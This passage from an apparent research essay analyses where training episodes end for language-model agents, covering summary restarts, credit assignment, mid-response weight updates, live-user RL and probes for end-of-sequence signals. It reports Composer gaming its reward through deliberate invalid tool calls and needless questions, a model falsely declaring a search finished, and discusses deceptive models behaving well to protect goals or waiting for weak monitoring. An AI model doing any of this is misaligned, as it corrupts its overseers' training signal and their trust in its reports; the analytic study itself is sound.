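Here R is the final reward, aₜ is an action, and cₜ is the context the model had when it took that action. A restart changes cₜ from the full history to the original task plus the latest summary, but it doesn't remove any terms from the sum. The summary is one of the actions, so R multiplies its term too, even though the reward comes after the restart.

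This works well only if the software calculates the advantage per rollout. Suppose a group contains a success with nine segments and a failure with one. If the software normalizes over segments, the mean reward is 0.9 and the success gets an advantage of only +0.33, compared with +1 if it normalizes over rollouts. On BrowseComp-Plus, a web research benchmark, Lu and colleagues' model reached 53.0% with one shared advantage per rollout and 49.0% when they normalized over segments.

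Allowing more summaries at test time than in training raised the score to 60.0%. This suggests the network hadn't learned to treat the last summary allowed in training as the end of the task. A different setup might teach a network to do so. Composer's context includes the number of earlier summaries, and if training always stopped after a fixed number, that count would work like the clock in Pardo and colleagues' time-aware agent.

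### Training a model to write for its successor

When the final reward applies to summaries, training directly rewards a network for helping a later run of itself that will have none of its activations. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of GLM-4.5-Air on coding tasks, with the same kind of restarts and the same final reward, but left the summary tokens out of the update for one version. Including them raised success from 64.5% to 66.4% on SWE-bench Verified and from 21.7% to 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, two tests of coding agents. The summaries grew longer and more detailed during training when the reward applied to them, and shorter when it didn't. The developers of GLM-5.2, a much larger open model, used the method in its training.

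These results show that rewards given after a restart can shape what a network writes before the restart. The network could have learned to write detailed summaries on request without having any goal concerning its successor.

The reward also can't reinforce notes that the model never writes. In *MEMENTO*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about whole books, some as long as 2.5 million tokens, with at most 20,000 tokens in context. The model searches the book and can save notes at any time. When the window fills up during training, the scaffold clears everything except the question, the instructions and the saved notes. Every token the model wrote gets the whole rollout's advantage, so a note in the first window can get credit for an answer in the third. The model also gets a small bonus for following certain note-taking rules, such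 as saving at least one note before each time the window is cleared.

The full system raised accuracy from 36.9% to 67.8%, but reinforcement learning alone didn't produce the note-taking. The original model rarely wrote useful notes, and within 20 training steps it had almost stopped working past its first context window. Before reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues had to fine-tune the model on successful searches to which a larger model had added notes afterwards. Even then, restarts soon fell to about 0.15 per rollout and rose only slightly later, so most training rollouts had no second window in which the notes could be used.

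The final reward is also a noisy measure of a summary, because so much else happens before the answer. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, add a more direct signal. After a restart, the software calculates how likely the same network would have been to choose each next token with its full history still in context. It then measures the gap with the KL divergence,

D = Σ p log(p/q)

where p is a token's probability given the summary and q is its probability given the full history. Suppose the model has two options and, with the full history, would open the right file with probability 0.9. If a poor summary reduces this to 0.3, D is 1.03. If a good summary gives 0.85, D is only 0.01. The summary loses reward in proportion to D, added up over the tokens of the next segment, and a second term trains the later actions toward what the network would have done with the full history.

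This raised success by 4.6 points on web research and 4.3 on coding, compared with the final reward alone. A network that met the objective perfectly would behave after a restart as if it had never happened, so training would have removed any sign of the boundary from its behavior.

Some systems don't clear all the activations. *MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper unrelated to the work on books with the same name, trained models to summarize each block of their reasoning. The software then deletes the block but keeps the summary's keys and values, which the model computed while it could still attend to the block. When the researchers recomputed these from the summary's text alone, accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition fell by 15 points. They could also recover information about the deleted block from the saved keys and values that wasn't in the summary's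 text. Someone who read only the summaries would therefore miss part of what passed from one block to the next.

### Where credit skips and fades

*ECHO* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls the segment number "only bookkeeping" when training gives every segment the same advantage. The number can matter more when training uses a critic. In the version of PPO that Li and colleagues use, the final reward's influence on a token shrinks by a constant factor with each later token. If the software handles each segment separately, it places the final reward at the end of every segment, which makes early actions look closer to the outcome than they were.

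Suppose the reward's weight shrinks by a factor of 0.9999 per token and the model writes 20,000 tokens after its first summary. The reward should reach the end of that summary with a weight of 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.14. Calculating each segment's advantages separately gives a weight of 1 instead. Li and colleagues correct this by multiplying each segment's advantages by the missing weight. Without this correction, success on SWE-bench Verified fell from 66.4% to 63.0%.

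ECHO spreads credit much less evenly than the shared-advantage methods. The model writes a short, numbered record of each turn in which it uses a tool. At each restart, it selects up to eight records to keep, and the scaffold also keeps the three latest turns. If the rollout beats its group's average, credit goes only to the final segment, the turns whose records are in the final context, and the text in which the model wrote and selected those records. Rollouts that do worse than average don't contribute.

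If the final context still contains the record of turn 4 but not that of turn 5, turn 4 gets credit across every restart in between, while turn 5 gets none, even though both are in the same segment. Whether the final reward counts for an action depends on what the model later keeps, so no single point in the rollout separates the actions that get credit from those that don't. With this method, a model reached 43.4% on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 36.1% for rolling summaries like those of Lu and colleagues and 28.9% for ordinary training in one window.

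### Memory that outlasts the reward

Information can also persist after credit assignment stops. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a guide for developers, describes a directory of files that persist between sessions, which Claude can create, update, delete and read as needed. Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, also loads some memory automatically. According to DevTools Summary's *Claude Code Now Remembers What It Learns Across Sessions*, it loads the first 200 lines of an index file at the start of each session.

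Anthropic's *How does Claude's memory work?* explains that in the chat app, Claude saves individual topics during a conversation instead of summarizing it afterwards. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation starts with that information. Each project has its own memory, and users can pause or reset memory at any time, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Information can therefore carry over between conversations but not between projects. It can also disappear during a conversation, because Anthropic offers a feature that clears old tool results as the context fills up.

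Suppose a developer trains a model on a series of tasks with a shared memory directory, but scores each task separately. Saving a note takes time in the current task and helps only in the next one. Plain gradient learning would discourage saving notes, as in Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma.

If all the rollouts in a GRPO group start from the same directory, an inherited note that helps them equally raises each reward and the group's average by the same amount, so it doesn't change the advantages. To encourage useful notes, the developer could reward them directly or give several tasks one shared reward. A shared reward would make the series of tasks much like a trial in meta-reinforcement learning.

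### Information against credit

Whether information crosses a boundary and whether credit does are separate questions, and all four combinations occur:

| | Later rewards count for earlier actions | Later rewards don't count |
|---|---|---|
| **Information reaches the network after the boundary** | Attempts within a meta-learning trial; segments of a summarized rollout | Separately rewarded tasks with shared memory files |
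| **No information reaches it** | Rounds of Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma under population-based training | Textbook episodes, such as games of chess |

In the bottom-left case, selection can favor cooperation even though the agent observes and remembers nothing.

In the top-left cell, an agent like RL² carries information from attempt to attempt in its hidden state, while a summarized rollout usually carries it as text. If only activations counted as information, the summarized segments would move to the bottom row. Their place in the table therefore depends on whether the text is part of the system that has the episode.

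### The network or the network with its scaffold

One argument for considering the network alone is that gradient updates change its weights and leave the scaffold as it was, so any goal that training produces has to be in the network. Probes also read the network's activations, which an ordinary restart clears. *TAMTRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits this view because it treats the text a model saves as its action at one step and part of its observation at the next. Notes then belong to the environment, like the pieces on a chessboard.

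Developers can also swap the scaffold without retraining the network. Zhang and colleagues trained their model with restarts that kept only the notes, then tested one version with a scaffold that also kept the turns since the latest note. Accuracy was 66.3%, compared with 65.4% with the original restarts. A network that works about equally well with different restart rules is unlikely to have one particular rule built into it.

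The case for the combined system is that it does the work and earns the reward. When Li and colleagues kept the coding model fixed and changed only the model that wrote the summaries, the success rate ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%. A plan can also last longer than any set of activations. Composer's Doom summary listed steps for the next run to take, and at the restart those steps existed only as text. An inspector who examined one context window at a time might find only a tendency to do whatever the notes list next and conclude that the model was short-sighted, even though the notes and the network together could carry out a plan that took hundreds of turns.

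In a system with two models, whether training has an episode can depend on which model is considered. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Context Bottleneck*, trained a small model to rewrite the working memory of a larger one, such as Gemini 3.0 Flash, whose weights stayed frozen. The larger model took every action in the web tasks, and its success or failure determined the small model's reward. The researchers treat the larger model as part of the environment. The small model therefore had an incentivized episode that lasted for the whole task, but the larger model had none in this training, even though it did the task.

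The incentivized episode belongs to whichever weights the optimizer updates, but the software that assigns the reward sets the episode's length. An inspector who used ReSum's definition and treated each segment as an episode would find beyond-episode goals in an agent that cared only about getting the current answer right. Treating the whole rollout as the episode avoids that false alarm, but the episode may then end several restarts after the activations being inspected are gone.

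## Weights that change during an episode or after deployment

A model that restarts from a summary loses its activations, but in the simplest setup it keeps the same weights. The textbook picture assumes that the weights also stay fixed throughout every episode and that the optimizer changes them afterwards. PPO breaks this assumption in long games. Many developers now change a language model's weights partway through a single response, and some keep changing them after the model is in use.

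### New weights in the middle of a response

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses, and the training software computes updates from the finished ones. If the software alternates between these two steps, every processor has to wait for the slowest response. The wait can be long. In one *Olmo 3* run, responses averaged 14,628 tokens but could reach 32,000.

*PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) reduced the waiting with in-flight weight updates. Some processors generate responses while others train. After each optimizer step, generation pauses briefly while the new weights load, then every unfinished response continues from the token where it stopped. The model keeps its KV cache, so with the new weights it attends to keys and values computed with the old ones. Recomputing the cache after each update is possible but takes time.

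Piché and colleagues point out that SEED RL, a 2019 system for training agents on video games, had already changed the weights during episodes, whereas the earlier IMPALA kept them constant throughout each episode.

To measure the effect of mixing model versions within a sequence, the researchers saved a 7-billion-parameter model after each of a series of consecutive updates. They then generated sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, switching to the next saved version about every 64 tokens. The mixed sequences stayed close, in KL divergence, to what the newest version alone would have generated. Sequences generated entirely by the oldest version diverged more as the gap between versions grew. Keeping the old cache increased the divergence only slightly compared with recomputing it.

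The method roughly doubled the speed of learning on 128 processors. *Olmo 3* reports a speedup of up to four times from in-flight updates, though its benchmark shows about 2.2 times, from 1,358 to 2,949 tokens per second.

The practice has since spread to much longer tasks. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 501-billion-parameter model whose reinforcement learning included coding, terminal use and web search. The weights changed after every optimizer step, and unfinished rollouts continued with the new weights. The median rollout took about 12 minutes, and about 2% took more than an hour. In roughly one in five training steps, at least one rollout had taken more than six hours.

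Beam handles the cache differently from PipelineRL. If the weights change while the model is writing a turn, the model finishes that turn with the old cache. At the start of the next turn, the software recomputes the whole context with the new weights but reuses a record of which parts of the network processed each token. Activations from the old weights therefore disappear at the end of a turn, which may be hours before the end of the episode.

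Developers limit the gap between versions of the weights because old data makes learning less efficient. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), allowing a larger gap between the weights that generated a response and the weights being trained slowed early progress. In *INTELLECT-3* (2025), Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues discarded any rollout generated by too many versions.

### Three sets of weights and one reward

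Suppose a model generates a 3,000-token response and receives new weights after tokens 1,000 and 2,000. The weights W₀ generate the first thousand tokens, W₁ the second thousand and W₂ the third. The answer is correct, so the software assigns an advantage of +1 to all 3,000 tokens. The optimizer then applies the update to the latest weights, which are W₂ at the earliest.

The two updates that arrived during the response were computed from other responses that had already finished. This response couldn't contribute to them because it had no reward yet. So the weights changed twice during the episode, but credit for the episode was still assigned across all its tokens.

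The optimizer also has to reinforce tokens that the current weights didn't generate. *Li²SAO* (2026) describes a system that stores the probability each token had when the model generated it. If W₀ gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the current weights give it 0.6, the training formula uses the ratio, 1.2, to adjust the token's influence. Because the correction applies to each token separately, it works even if different versions of the weights generated different parts of the response.

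Mixed weights also make a rollout harder to inspect. When W₂ generates token 2,001 with the old cache, it attends to keys and values computed with W₀ for the first thousand tokens and with W₁ for the second thousand. A researcher who later runs the finished text through W₂ alone will get activations that never occurred during the rollout. The difference may be small, but the transcript and the final weights aren't quite enough to reconstruct what happened.

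Training software can usually identify exactly where the weights changed. Beam's software, for example, records which version of the weights produced each token. The network doesn't receive this record, and the text contains little evidence of the change. Reflection AI measured a median KL divergence of 0.00022 per token between the predictions of the weights that generated the text and those of the weights in training, which were five versions ahead on average. Right after a restart, when the two sets of weights were identical, numerical differences still produced a divergence of 0.000087.

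This signal is faint. By a rough calculation, an observer who knew both sets of probabilities exactly would need about 13,600 tokens to tell, with odds of 20 to 1, which weights wrote a passage. Those odds require ln 20, or about 3.0, units of evidence, and each token provides 0.00022. A network in the middle of a response has no copy of its old weights to compare with, so it would probably do worse on the text alone, although mismatches in an old cache might give it another clue.

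### What an old cache can carry

A cache can carry more than a record of the text. In *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026) had one version of a model read a long list of records. They then gave its cache to another version, which had to return the value for a given key.

The base model that DeepSeek-V4-Flash was trained from scored 0% with its own cache, typically restating the question instead of answering. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash's cache, it scored 91% on lists of about 2,000 tokens, although its weights hadn't changed. The prompt included an instruction to return only the value, and the cache seems to have passed on DeepSeek-V4-Flash's processing of that instruction.

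The effect of reusing an old cache varied widely. On lists of 32,000 tokens, an old cache reduced one Qwen model's accuracy from 55% to 13%, while a GLM model did slightly better with an old cache than with its own. In the DeepSeek update that Tao and colleagues studied in most detail, reuse changed the model's predictions much more as the context grew in the retrieval task, but not when the model continued ordinary text.

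These updates were between released versions, which differ far more than weights from consecutive optimizer steps, so an in-flight update should have a much smaller effect. But the results show that the old weights can still have an influence after an update. They also suggest caution about extending Piché and colleagues' measurement, which used sequences of at most 2,048 tokens, to much longer rollouts with more retrieval.

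### Learning from the text while reading it

In test-time training, a model changes its own weights while someone is using it. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal et al., 2025) uses this in place of attention to the whole context. With the paper's method, TTT-E2E, the model attends only to the most recent 8,000 or so tokens. It retains older information by taking a gradient step on each batch of about 1,000 tokens as it reads. The steps change only some of the weights in the last quarter of the network's layers.

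Let ℓᵢ(W) be the average next-token loss on batch i with weights W. After reading that batch, the model updates its weights to

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η∇ℓᵢ(Wᵢ₋₁)

where η sets the size of the step. Each batch therefore trains the weights that will predict the next one. Before deployment, the developers choose the starting weights W₀ to minimize the loss over the whole process, averaged over many training sequences. For a sequence of n batches, this is

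L(W₀) = [ℓ₁(W₀) + ℓ₂(W₁) + … + ℓₙ(Wₙ₋₁)] / n

Every term after the first depends on W₀ through the updates. To minimize L, the optimizer has to calculate how a change in W₀ would alter those updates and, through them, the later losses. TTT-E2E therefore gives the network credit for how an update will change its later predictions, which ordinary pretraining does not. In a small demonstration without attention, updating the network on the text barely helped when W₀ had been trained in the ordinary way, but when W₀ had been trained for the updates, the network did almost as well as one with full attention.

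With 3 billion parameters, TTT-E2E had a lower loss than a standard transformer throughout contexts of 128,000 tokens and processed them 2.7 times as fast, but it was much worse at recalling details. When Tandon and colleagues hid a passkey in a text of that length, the standard transformer found it 99% of the time and TTT-E2E 6% of the time. TTT-E2E was also 3.4 times slower to train on sequences of 8,000 tokens.

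The model applies the same rule to its own writing. Once it has written enough tokens to fill a batch, it takes a gradient step on them, which changes the weights it uses to write the rest. But Tandon and colleagues optimized W₀ on existing documents, so their training didn't reward the model for choosing words that would change its weights in a particular way.

In training, each sequence starts again from W₀. A sequence that packed several documents together would need further resets in the middle, which slowed training. The researchers avoided these resets by discarding every document shorter than 8,000 tokens. Resetting is a choice, however. They cite an earlier experiment in which a robot controller improved much more when its weights carried over from one moment to the next. The developer of a chatbot with test-time training would have to decide whether to reset the weights to W₀ after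 each conversation, after each project or never.

The changing weights can also be described as memory, though the calculation is the same. Tandon and colleagues note that TTT-E2E is a kind of recurrent network whose hidden state consists of weights. On this description, returning to W₀ is a state reset like the one between chess games, and the updates between resets are no more "training" than changes in RL²'s hidden state are.

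### Training on live users

Test-time training adapts a model to one text, while Cursor updates a single model for many users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that can produce a new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) every five hours. Cursor used the technique on Tab, its code-completion model, before applying it to Composer.

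In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint and converts their responses into rewards. It updates all of the model's weights, then tests the result for regressions. If the new checkpoint does well enough, it replaces the old one. A short cycle matters because it means the data comes from the model being updated, or a nearly identical one.

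Composer 1.5 improved modestly in comparisons run on live users. Its edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster.

Composer also learned to exploit how Cursor calculated rewards. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data. Cursor fixed this by counting such calls as negative examples.

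In a second exploit, Composer asked clarifying questions instead of editing, because part of the reward depended on its edits and asking a question avoided the penalty for a bad one. Suppose a good edit earns +1, a bad one −1 and a question 0. If an edit has a 40% chance of being good, its expected reward is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so asking earns more on average even when the request is clear. Cursor noticed the shift toward questions while monitoring the model and changed the reward. Without that change, according to Jackson and colleagues, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply.

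Both exploits also affected what the next checkpoint could learn from. Broken calls removed examples of failure from the training data, and unnecessary questions left fewer edits for users to judge. A checkpoint's code can also become part of the project its successor works on. If Monday's checkpoint writes a confusing function and Tuesday's has to repair it, Tuesday's rewards depend partly on Monday's behavior. Similarly, Krueger and colleagues' simulated recommender changed the audience it later learned from.

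Training doesn't necessarily favor checkpoints that make things easier for their successors. If the reward for an edit comes only from the user's reaction to it, the update gives no credit for better results on Tuesday. The tests before each release select among checkpoints, but they measure performance on test tasks, so they wouldn't directly reward a checkpoint for improving its successor's data.

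Composer currently gets a user's reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for hours between reactions. If a user came back after six hours, a newer checkpoint might have replaced the one that did the work. The reward could still train the newer weights, just as the reward in the 3,000-token example trains weights that didn't write the whole response.

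### What "across parameter updates" picks out

Hubinger and colleagues' first condition for deceptive alignment is that a model's objective "extends across parameter updates". This was easy to apply to their robot, but here quite ordinary objectives meet the condition, and they differ from case to case:

| Setup | An ordinary objective that crosses an update | What the update responds to |
|---|---|---|
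| In-flight updates | Finishing the current response correctly | Other responses that finished earlier |
| TTT-E2E | Predicting the rest of the current document | The text the model has just read or written |
| Cursor's training cycle | Writing an edit that is still in use tomorrow | Users' reactions to the current checkpoint |

With in-flight updates, almost any model that tries to finish what it is writing meets the condition. Whether a model meets it also depends on the training schedule. If a developer kept the same prompts and rewards but switched to waiting for every response to finish before loading new weights, an objective limited to one response would no longer extend across an update, even though the objective itself had not changed.

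In TTT-E2E, an objective that covers a document of 128 batches extends across 127 updates, all of which occur before the weights return to W₀. An objective confined to the document is still short-term in any ordinary sense. The reset removes far more of what the weights have learned from the text than any one update does, but the condition doesn't mention resets.

Cursor's cycle is the closest to what Hubinger and colleagues had in mind, because its updates respond to what the model does. A model that wanted some behavior to survive into later checkpoints would have a reason to influence the rewards. But a model that wants an edit to last until tomorrow also meets the condition, and a user would hope the model wants that.

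Training of this kind also removes the limit that Carlsmith based on the end date of training. If a company plans to keep training on users indefinitely, there is no known end date. The incentivized episode can still be finite, for example if the software credits each action only for the next hour, but its limit then has to come from how the software assigns credit.

The lack of an end date also affects a model that is waiting for training to stop. If all five of the robot's runs were training, it could visit corner B only once, no matter when it went, so it would gain nothing by waiting. But a model could still wait for another opportunity, such as a period of weak monitoring, or try to stop the updates itself.

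### Updates that alter goals

One could reply that this takes the phrase too literally. Hubinger and colleagues were concerned with updates that could replace a model's objective, as in the robot example. On that reading, neither an in-flight update that slightly changes the probabilities of a few words nor most steps of test-time training would count. The condition would then apply only to a model that cares about what happens after its goals might have changed.

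This reading fits the argument for deceptive alignment much better, but it is harder to apply. Weights change at every optimizer step, so an inspector would need some way to tell which changes affect a goal. A small divergence between two versions doesn't rule out a changed goal, because they could write nearly identical text in ordinary tasks and still make different choices in a rare situation where the goal matters.

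Goals may also change gradually. Suppose each update raises the importance a model gives to speed, relative to correctness, by 0.1%. No single update looks like a change of goal, but after 1,000 updates the ratio is about 2.7 times what it was. The inspector would have to choose a threshold for what counts as a change of goal and decide whether to apply it to each update or to many together.

Comparing the weights before and after an update also misses the most important case, which is a deceptive model that behaves well so that training will leave its goal alone. If the model succeeds, the actual updates don't alter its goal. The update that matters is the one that would have followed if the model had openly pursued that goal.

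Researchers could test this by copying the model partway through training. They would have one copy act on the suspected goal, apply the resulting training update to it, and compare the two copies' choices in many situations. If the copy that acted on the goal still had it after the update, the model would have had little need to wait to protect the goal from that update. The test would not show whether the model had predicted this, though, and its reason for waiting depends on what it predicts.

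To run the test, researchers need a candidate goal and a reliable way to recognize it in both copies. The proposals for inspecting a model's internals were supposed to provide that. On this reading, an inspector can't use "across parameter updates" to decide where to start looking for a goal, because they have to find the goal before they can work out which updates matter.

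## Internal signals that track where a sequence ends

A researcher could look for a signal in a network's activations that marks the current episode's end, instead of starting from a goal. But networks can learn to represent the end of a sentence, an answer or a conversation whether or not rewards stop counting there. The researcher therefore needs a test that shows whether a signal tracks where rewards stop counting or some other kind of ending.

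### A test with twin models

Two copies of one model could train with the same starting weights, prompts, resets and update schedule, and differ only in the credit boundary, the point after which rewards no longer affect the update for an earlier action. Each rollout contains task A followed by task B in a single context window. In the short-credit copy, only A's reward counts for the tokens in A, while in the long-credit copy, B's reward counts for them too. If A offers a shortcut that gains 1 point in A but loses 3 points in B, training favors the shortcut in the short-credit copy, where it is worth +1, and discourages it in the long-credit copy, where it is worth −2.

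An internal variable would count as an episode boundary if it met these requirements:

1. It moves with the credit boundary. When both twins read the same transcript, the variable marks the end of A in the short-credit twin and the end of B in the long-credit twin. They have to read the same transcript because they will learn to write different text, and a probe could pick up on that instead.
2. Editing it changes choices that trade reward before the boundary against reward after it. If researchers edit the long-credit twin's activations so that the variable marks the end of A, the model takes the shortcut more often. The reverse edit makes the short-credit twin take it less often.
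3. Editing it leaves other choices alone. A choice between 1 point early in A and 3 points late in A shouldn't change, because both come before either boundary. If it does change, the edit may simply have made the model less patient.

A network could fail this test and still be short-sighted. The short-credit twin might learn a habit of taking shortcuts without any variable that represents where A ends. Krueger and colleagues' REINFORCE agent cannot hold such a variable, because its whole policy is one number.

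None of the studies below runs this test, and perhaps nobody has. The MONA experiments come close to supplying the twins, since they use models trained on the same scores with different credit boundaries, but they compare the models' behavior, not their activations. Other researchers have looked inside models for signals that could be mistaken for a boundary or form part of one.

### Tokens that mark an end

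The most obvious candidate is a response to a delimiter, such as an end-of-text token or a special token that marks chat turns. Models represent boundaries in ordinary text. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists several internal features (patterns of activation that respond to a particular kind of input) labeled as sentence or paragraph boundaries. One responds to the periods that end sentences. Another also responds to line breaks, ellipses and dashes, often when the next word is capitalized. A third also responds to small words such as "to" and "even" at transitions between clauses. The labels describe what activates each feature but don't establish how the network uses it.

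These boundaries mark units much shorter than an episode. The attention measurements by Zhao, Qu and colleagues are more relevant to end-of-text tokens. They are evidence against a clean reset, because the models still attended heavily to text before the token.

A signal that detects delimiters perfectly can still be wrong about credit. If an agent takes 30 turns to finish a task and gets one reward at the end, its transcript contains 30 turn endings. A probe that detects all of them would mark the end of the episode incorrectly 29 times. It would also respond at the same places in both twins, because they process the same tokens.

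In a rollout with a single response, the final end token is the last thing the model writes, and no later prediction depends on it. The reward trains the network to choose this token at the right moment, but can't train it to compute anything after reading the token. Activations recorded at that position therefore reflect computation shaped by other training, such as pretraining on packed documents or conversations with several turns. Activations shortly before the end, when the model is approaching the decision to stop, are a better place to look.

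### Estimating how much is left

In July 2026, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, tested whether a linear probe can read from a model's activations how many tokens remain in its response. If a response has T tokens, including the one that ends it, the target at position t is

r = T − t

This number falls by one with each token and reaches 0 at the end. The main experiments used three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B. In two of the seven datasets, the model counts up or down between 0 and a given number, so the prompt fixes the length. The other five are GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions), OpenThoughts-1k (problems that call for long reasoning) and TriviaQA (trivia).

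One probe reads the activations at the last token of the prompt and predicts the total length before the model has written anything. The other reads the activations at every position in the response and predicts what remains. The researchers compared both with a constant guess, the median for that dataset. They also compared the second probe with a countdown that starts from the first probe's prediction and subtracts one per token. For Llama, the average errors in tokens were:

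| Dataset | Before the response: constant guess | Before: probe | During the response: constant guess | During: countdown | During: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting up | 150 | 30 | 118 | 30 | 34 |
| Counting down | 150 | 5 | 118 | 5 | 4 |
| GSM8K | 59 | 42 | 70 | 44 | 37 |
| MATH | 166 | 115 | 151 | 123 | 110 |
| MMLU-Pro | 204 | 117 | 172 | 123 | 124 |
| OpenThoughts-1k | 212 | 142 | 188 | 129 | 131 |
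| TriviaQA | 58 | 44 | 61 | 61 | 50 |

Across the three models, the first probe's error on the five natural-language datasets was between 57% and 88% of the constant guess's. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because the models choose tokens partly at random. When Merzouk and colleagues had Llama answer each GSM8K question ten times, a response's length differed from the median of the other nine by about 35 tokens on average, not far below the probe's error of 42. A simpler predictor that used only the prompt's length and words had an error of 50.5, so it achieved about half of the probe's improvement over the constant guess.

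The second probe beat the constant guess in all 20 combinations of model and dataset that the researchers tested. It beat the countdown by more than a token in 13 of them, roughly tied in 2 and did worse in 5. In most cases, the activations contain an estimate that is revised as the response develops, rather than just the initial estimate minus the number of tokens generated since.

The signal generalizes only partly across datasets. Probes trained on one natural-language dataset beat a constant guess on a different dataset in 29 of 44 cases, while probes trained on counting did so in 2 of 28.

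### What happens at "Wait"

Reasoning models sometimes write "Wait" when they backtrack from a possible mistake. A countdown would keep falling at that point, but an estimate of the remaining work should rise. Merzouk and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, because the larger models rarely backtracked on such easy problems. "Wait" appeared 55 times in 1,287 responses. On average, the probe's estimate rose by 72.8 tokens at these points, compared with a drop of 0.7 at matched positions without the word.

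The jump could mean that the model is revising its expectations, but the probe may simply have learned to add tokens whenever it detects "Wait", which usually comes before a lot more text. The comparison can't rule out this second explanation because the matched positions had other tokens. The absolute estimates could also be far off. In one response, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the estimate rose from 71 to 277 when about 800 tokens remained.

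They then steered the model by adding a vector along the probe's direction to its activations as it wrote. At one layer of Llama, this changed the average length of a GSM8K response from 227 tokens to as few as 155 or as many as 283, depending on the direction and strength of the steering, with little loss of fluency. At two earlier layers, the results were erratic. The researchers didn't compare against a random direction or measure whether the answers stayed correct. They conclude that the probe's direction can control length, but leave open whether the model uses it without steering.

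In *LARFT*, a method for training models to follow length instructions, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) seem to take the opposite view, that models control length poorly because they lack an internal representation of it. They trained models both to count the words in their own past responses and to hit a requested length, which improved scores on length instructions by about 21 points. One of their models was a Llama-3.1-8B, the same type in which Merzouk and colleagues found a length signal. The results are compatible if that signal is a rough forecast of when the response will finish, since a model needs much more than that to write exactly 500 words on request.

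The probe results also cover only responses that ended naturally. Merzouk and colleagues discarded any that reached the 1,024-token limit, including 31% to 37.5% of Llama's responses on OpenThoughts-1k. The results therefore provide no evidence about whether a model can tell that a length limit is about to cut it off, which is the case where the distinction between termination and truncation matters.

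### Progress through long reasoning

Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, looked for the fraction of the reasoning a model has completed, rather than the number of tokens left. They divided each reasoning trace (the text a model writes before its answer) into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to identify the part from the activations at a single token. On mathematics problems, the probes were right 27% to 36% of the time in three small models, compared with 10% for random guessing.

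Accuracy fell when the researchers tested the same probes on traces longer than 16,000 tokens, which they had excluded from the probes' training. The best probe for Qwen3-4B fell from 35.9% to 21.2%. In DeepScaleR-1.5B, a mathematics model, accuracy on long traces was about 13%, barely above chance. The evidence for a boundary signal is therefore weakest on long traces, where one would be most useful because reinforcement learning rollouts often run to such lengths.

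Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues caution that even the better results may reflect a token's position and the usual length of a trace rather than progress toward a solution. Progress is also hard to define before the trace ends. A model that has written 2,000 tokens is 50% of the way through if it will write another 2,000, but 25% if it will write another 6,000. If the final length depends on tokens the model has not yet sampled, its current activations cannot determine which figure is right.

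### A countdown that ends too early

Even a perfect remaining-length probe could mark the wrong place in an agent that restarts from summaries. Suppose a rollout has three context windows, in which the model writes 12,000, 12,000 and 6,000 tokens. It ends the first two windows with summaries and the third with its answer. The answer is correct, and the software assigns an advantage of +1 to every token, as in ReSum.

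| Position | Tokens left in this window | Tokens left in the rollout | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of window 1 | 12,000 | 30,000 | +1 |
| End of window 1 | 0 | 18,000 | +1 |
| End of window 2 | 0 | 6,000 | +1 |
| End of window 3 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The probe is trained to predict the distance to the next end token, so its estimate reaches zero three times. Treating the first zero as the end of the episode would put the boundary at token 12,000, but training assigns credit up to token 30,000.

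Now suppose the developer scores each window separately and stops credit at the end of each. On the same text, the countdown would still reach zero at the same three places, so it fails the first requirement of the twin test. A probe for the tokens left in the whole rollout would match the credit boundary in the first setup but not in the second.

A model's internal signal that it is running out of tokens can also be wrong. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 (2026) describes a case in which the model was supposed to search a knowledge base exhaustively but stopped after one tool call, declaring that no relevant papers existed. Anthropic examined its activations with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates activations into short descriptions. The descriptions included "token budget exhaustion / early termination", although a counter in the model's context showed 2.43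 million tokens remaining. Anthropic warns that these descriptions can be hallucinations, and that they show associations rather than reasoning. If this description is accurate, the model had an internal signal of an approaching end when it had neither run low on tokens nor finished the task.

### Recognizing a test

A model might also represent more explicitly that it is in an interaction someone will score. Most research on this concerns evaluation awareness, the ability to distinguish tests from real use.

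Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They took 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator, and averaged the difference in activations to get a direction. They measured how well this direction separated real users' prompts from benchmark questions. In every model, the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen user prompt ranks as more "real" than a randomly chosen benchmark question.

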